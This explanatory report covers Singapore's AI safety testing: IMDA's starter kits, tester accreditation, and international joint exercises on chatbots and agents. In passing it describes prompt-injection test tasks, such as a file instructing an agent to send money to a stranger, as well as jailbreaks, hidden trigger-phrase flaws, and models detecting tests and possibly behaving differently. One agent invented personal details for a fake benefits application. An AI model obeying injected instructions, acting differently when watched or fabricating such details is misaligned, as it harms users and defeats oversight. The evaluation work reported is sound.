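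The agent kit therefore covers the steps an agent takes to reach a result. Testers check which tools it uses, what information it looks at and what decisions it makes. They also look for mistaken or unauthorised actions, and check that the agent keeps to its permissions and that the safeguards work. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. IMDA consulted the Singapore AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

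On the same day, Ng named the first five companies the Foundation had accredited as AI testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Participants in the pilot had asked for an accreditation scheme. The Foundation examines each firm's technical skill, track record and finances. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only particular kinds of testing.

All five firms or their parent networks had been testers in the pilot, and IMDA listed Resaro in 2025 as one of the Foundation's nine premier members. The Foundation is now vouching for companies it works with closely, though some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small market. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, about a test it ran with IMDA and Singapore Airlines, argues that outside testers find blind spots and build trust. The argument is reasonable, but Resaro sells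 such tests, and the argument would be more persuasive if customers could see how often accredited testers find serious problems.

### What the tests can miss

The pilot does not show how often generative AI fails in Singapore. The participants volunteered, so they were probably more careful than most, and the organisations chose which risks to test. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the results. They say they wanted to learn how companies choose and run tests. Confidentiality may also have made it easier to recruit a hospital or a bank, but it means outsiders cannot check whether testing made the products safer.

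IMDA also sets no common pass mark. It argues that there can't be one, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. It tells each organisation to set its own threshold before testing, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the results, but an organisation may lower its threshold afterwards if it can justify the change. For illegal content such as terrorist material, IMDA recommends accepting no failures on a benchmark. Elsewhere it suggests comparing the application with a human worker, a rival product or an earlier version.

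Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses 1,600 prompts and has a default passing threshold of 95% safe answers, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. IMDA adds that even one failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice, calls for investigation. Different thresholds are reasonable for different products, but a customer learns very little from hearing that a company used the starter kit unless the company also publishes its threshold and its score.

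Rare failures are harder to find than IMDA suggests. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases. IMDA, using a figure from one of them, says it takes roughly 10,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of finding a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000. If an application fails on one prompt in 10,000 on average, a random set of 10,000 prompts has only a 63% chance of including a failure. The higher number strengthens IMDA's advice to use red teaming and simulated users to look for likely weak points, instead of relying on more test prompts.

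Testing an application can also miss dangers in the model inside it. The hospital's tests would not have revealed whether the model could help someone attack a computer network, or whether it had a hidden flaw that only a particular phrase would trigger. The Foundation calls work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient", and intends application testing to add to it. IMDA also tells companies to consider the model developer's test results and to check that their application is at least as safe as the model it uses. This makes sense for a hospital, which has neither the staff nor the access to examine a model in depth, but it leaves the hospital dependent on developer tests that the starter kit does not check.

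Singapore also does some testing of models. In late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, had more than 350 people from nine countries red-team four language models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages. This work is useful in a region that most benchmarks neglect, but it did not test whether a model could escape human control.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it realises that someone is testing it. If a new version of an agent misbehaved less often in a test but also recognised the test more often, it would be hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

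This matters little for a program that summarises colonoscopy reports, but much more for an agent with access to a company's systems. In its lessons from testing agents, the UK AI Security Institute recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly because they may make a model less likely to detect the simulation. It also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, which can reveal unsafe intentions even when the outcome is harmless. IMDA advises reading an agent's logs and continuing to monitor it after release. This should help too, because the agent is doing real work by then, though its mistakes also affect real people.

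## How does Singapore work with other countries on AI safety?

Singapore matches its testing framework to foreign ones, tests AI models jointly with other governments, and hosts scientists who try to agree on what to research. Wong told Foo in 2025 that Singapore is a small country with an open market, so taking part in international discussions "has always been in our DNA". Another reason she gave is that AI passes through several companies, which may be in different countries. She wants countries to work out their shared priorities and "what we think good looks like".

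Teo (2026) compares AI to aviation in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*. She told a panel that Singapore makes no aircraft but has to care how other countries build and maintain them, because millions of people pass through its airport. The comparison is a little awkward for Singapore, since aviation authorities can ground an unsafe plane and there is no comparable system for AI models.

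### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Wong told Foo that Singapore had mapped AI Verify to three other frameworks: the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI; and the G7's reporting framework for AI developers.

To test a loan model for fairness under AI Verify, for example, a bank compares the model's error rates for different groups. NIST's framework calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A crosswalk can therefore put the two in the same row, and the bank can use one set of results for both. ISO/IEC 42001 is a looser match because it is mostly about how the bank runs itself. It requires the bank to have a process for assessing how its AI affects individuals and groups. The error rates are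 good evidence for that assessment, but they don't show that anyone is responsible for it or acts on the findings.

Wong said that a company using AI Verify would "most likely be aligned" with the other frameworks, which "lowers the cost of compliance for businesses in a tangible sense". She is probably right that a crosswalk saves some work, because experts don't have to work out the overlaps themselves. Companies in the assurance pilot were short of experts' time.

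But she gave no figures, and the savings are limited. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to pay for an audit. AI Verify and NIST's framework are both voluntary, so a company saves money on those only if it would otherwise have followed both. Her list did not include the EU's AI Act, which does impose compliance costs.

### The 2024 pilot with the US and UK

Singapore belongs to a network of government bodies that test AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, as the British government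 announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Wong told Foo that Singapore and Japan led the network's work on technical testing.

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The institutes wanted to find out whether three governments testing the same model would get the same results. They knew some of the benchmarks were probably too easy for it.

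Singapore, the UK and the US at first got different scores for the same model on a set of primary-school maths problems. Singapore's score was 89.9%, the UK's was 94.8% and the US's was 96.4%. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

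On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the gap was wider, although no team had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the US team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. A score therefore depends partly on the tester's effort, which is a serious problem in tests of whether a model can do something dangerous.

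### Testing in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Malay, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. Partner institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages their staff knew.

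On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

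The institutes also had a third model mark the answers, and compared its marks with those given by people. The marks differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language. Often the model being tested had given a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, the prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, and the tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The marking model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker did not.

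These results come from one run per language, with few human markers. Vij and colleagues also found that translating prompts is not enough, because a prompt full of English names or about a celebrity unknown in the target country may not test what it was meant to.

### Testing agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which had two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

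Singapore's part tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless but came with a prompt injection, such as an instruction in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. Requests in a third group were vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The agent could pass that task by leaving out the password or asking the user what to do.

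The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. The best result for any model and type of risk was 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the exercise on chatbots. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises are not directly comparable, but think the gap may mean agents are harder to make safe.

However, agents could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or, in the third group, by being unable to work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. The weaker model's score of 23% therefore doesn't mean that it behaved dangerously the rest of the time, and a more capable model might score better without being any more careful.

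Marking was also harder. Depending on the language, one marking model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both models treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed with each other on some tasks, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test starts.

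Some agents identified the test as a simulation. One made up personal details for a fake application for a US Social Security number, then wrote that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is hard to know whether it would have refused if the application had seemed real.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia had two open models attempt hacking puzzles, and changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of puzzles affected it most. Doubling the amount of text a model could use barely raised the score, and ten attempts at each puzzle gave results hardly more certain than five, so other testers can save money by using less text and fewer attempts.

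The US is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, although it was still a member of the network in July 2026. That month the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. Much of the guide covers problems that came up in the pilot, such as recording test settings and getting a model to perform at its best. Singapore's institute also published a paper on testing whole AI systems instead of only the models inside them. The network plans to work on agents next.

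### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss which problems in AI safety most need research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the research into three areas:

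- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- **Assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, including the risk that people lose control of a system.
- **Control:** monitoring a system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Song and colleagues argue that competitors can share some of this work while giving up little, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information. They leave out policy research, and say technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

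Wong told Foo that Singapore was "simply acting as a convener and a neutral platform". This is mostly fair, though "simply" understates Singapore's role. Eight scientists from institutions in the US, Canada, China and Singapore prepared the first draft, and few other places could have got American and Chinese researchers to put their names to the same document. But two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for IMDA, and one of them, Lee Wan Sie, was on the steering committee for the next edition.

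That edition followed a second meeting in May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make societal resilience, previously part of control, a fourth area. They argue that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough, so hospitals, banks and governments also have to prepare for failures. They also call for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

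A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Several, including limited access, traceable identity and human oversight, were already in IMDA's own framework. Under others, people should be able to interrupt an agent and understand what it is doing. Some of the principles are already fairly easy to put into practice, but keeping groups of agents stable is still a research problem.

Both editions list Wong as a contributor, but neither is a statement of her views or of Singapore's policy. The 2025 edition says that contributors take part as individuals, and Bengio and colleagues say their edition is "not a policy document".

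### Her seat on the International AI Safety Report panel

A British government list updated in July 2025 names Wong as Singapore's nominee to the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel advises the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, on its content. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN were each invited to nominate someone.

Wong's role on the panel was limited. Members gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy, so its findings on loss of control, for example, shouldn't be cited as Wong's views. Members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, and Wong was partly doing this when she praised the report in February 2026.

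### Regional work, standards and access to models

Wong leads an OECD working group on data privacy and AI, part of a group of 70 or 80 experts. Ministers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, endorsed a guide on AI governance and ethics in early 2024. Wong told Roy Choudhury later that year that a working group would follow, and Singapore now leads it. Teo said in February 2026 that ASEAN should start with dangers its members already face, such as abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks, because ministers may lose interest if the discussion seems too theoretical.

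Singapore is also trying to turn its testing methods into an international standard. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced the proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on 20 April. The proposed standard covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, and builds on AI Verify and the starter kit. If other countries adopt it, testers could follow one method instead of reconciling several.

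Testers also need access to the models. On 12 June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum to develop tests together, including tests of how safely models work in different languages, and to explore how Singapore could get access to frontier models, the most advanced ones (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). That spring, Anthropic had kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and given it only to selected firms, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. IMDA said that earlier access helps "trusted partners" strengthen their defences.

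IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer of frontier models, but noted that it has its own model and offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. However, access to a model already on sale is not early access. An agreement with a leading developer looks more promising. Anthropic signed one with MDDI in October, pledging technical exchanges to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

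### Do common measurements have to come first?

None of this work binds developers, who can ignore the Consensus or release a model that did badly in a joint test. The tests also put little pressure on companies, because Vij and colleagues do not reveal which of the two models they tested did worse, and Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested.

Wong says countries use frameworks and testing to agree on what good looks like, and the 2024 pilot supports her. If several countries had allowed only models that scored at least 92% on the maths test, Llama would have passed in the US and the UK but failed in Singapore because of a few software settings. A legal pass mark for agents would currently be even more arbitrary, given how often the markers disagreed.

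But this is an argument against pass marks, which many rules don't need. A government can require developers to report serious incidents, or to give outside testers access, before anyone agrees on how to score an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". Teo also accepts that some requirements should be mandatory, because users cannot check the safety of AI themselves, but she has not said which requirements.

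Waiting also has a drawback, because the AI systems being tested keep changing. The network had only just learned how to test chatbots in several languages when it had to rethink its tasks, tools and marking to test agents, which companies were already using.
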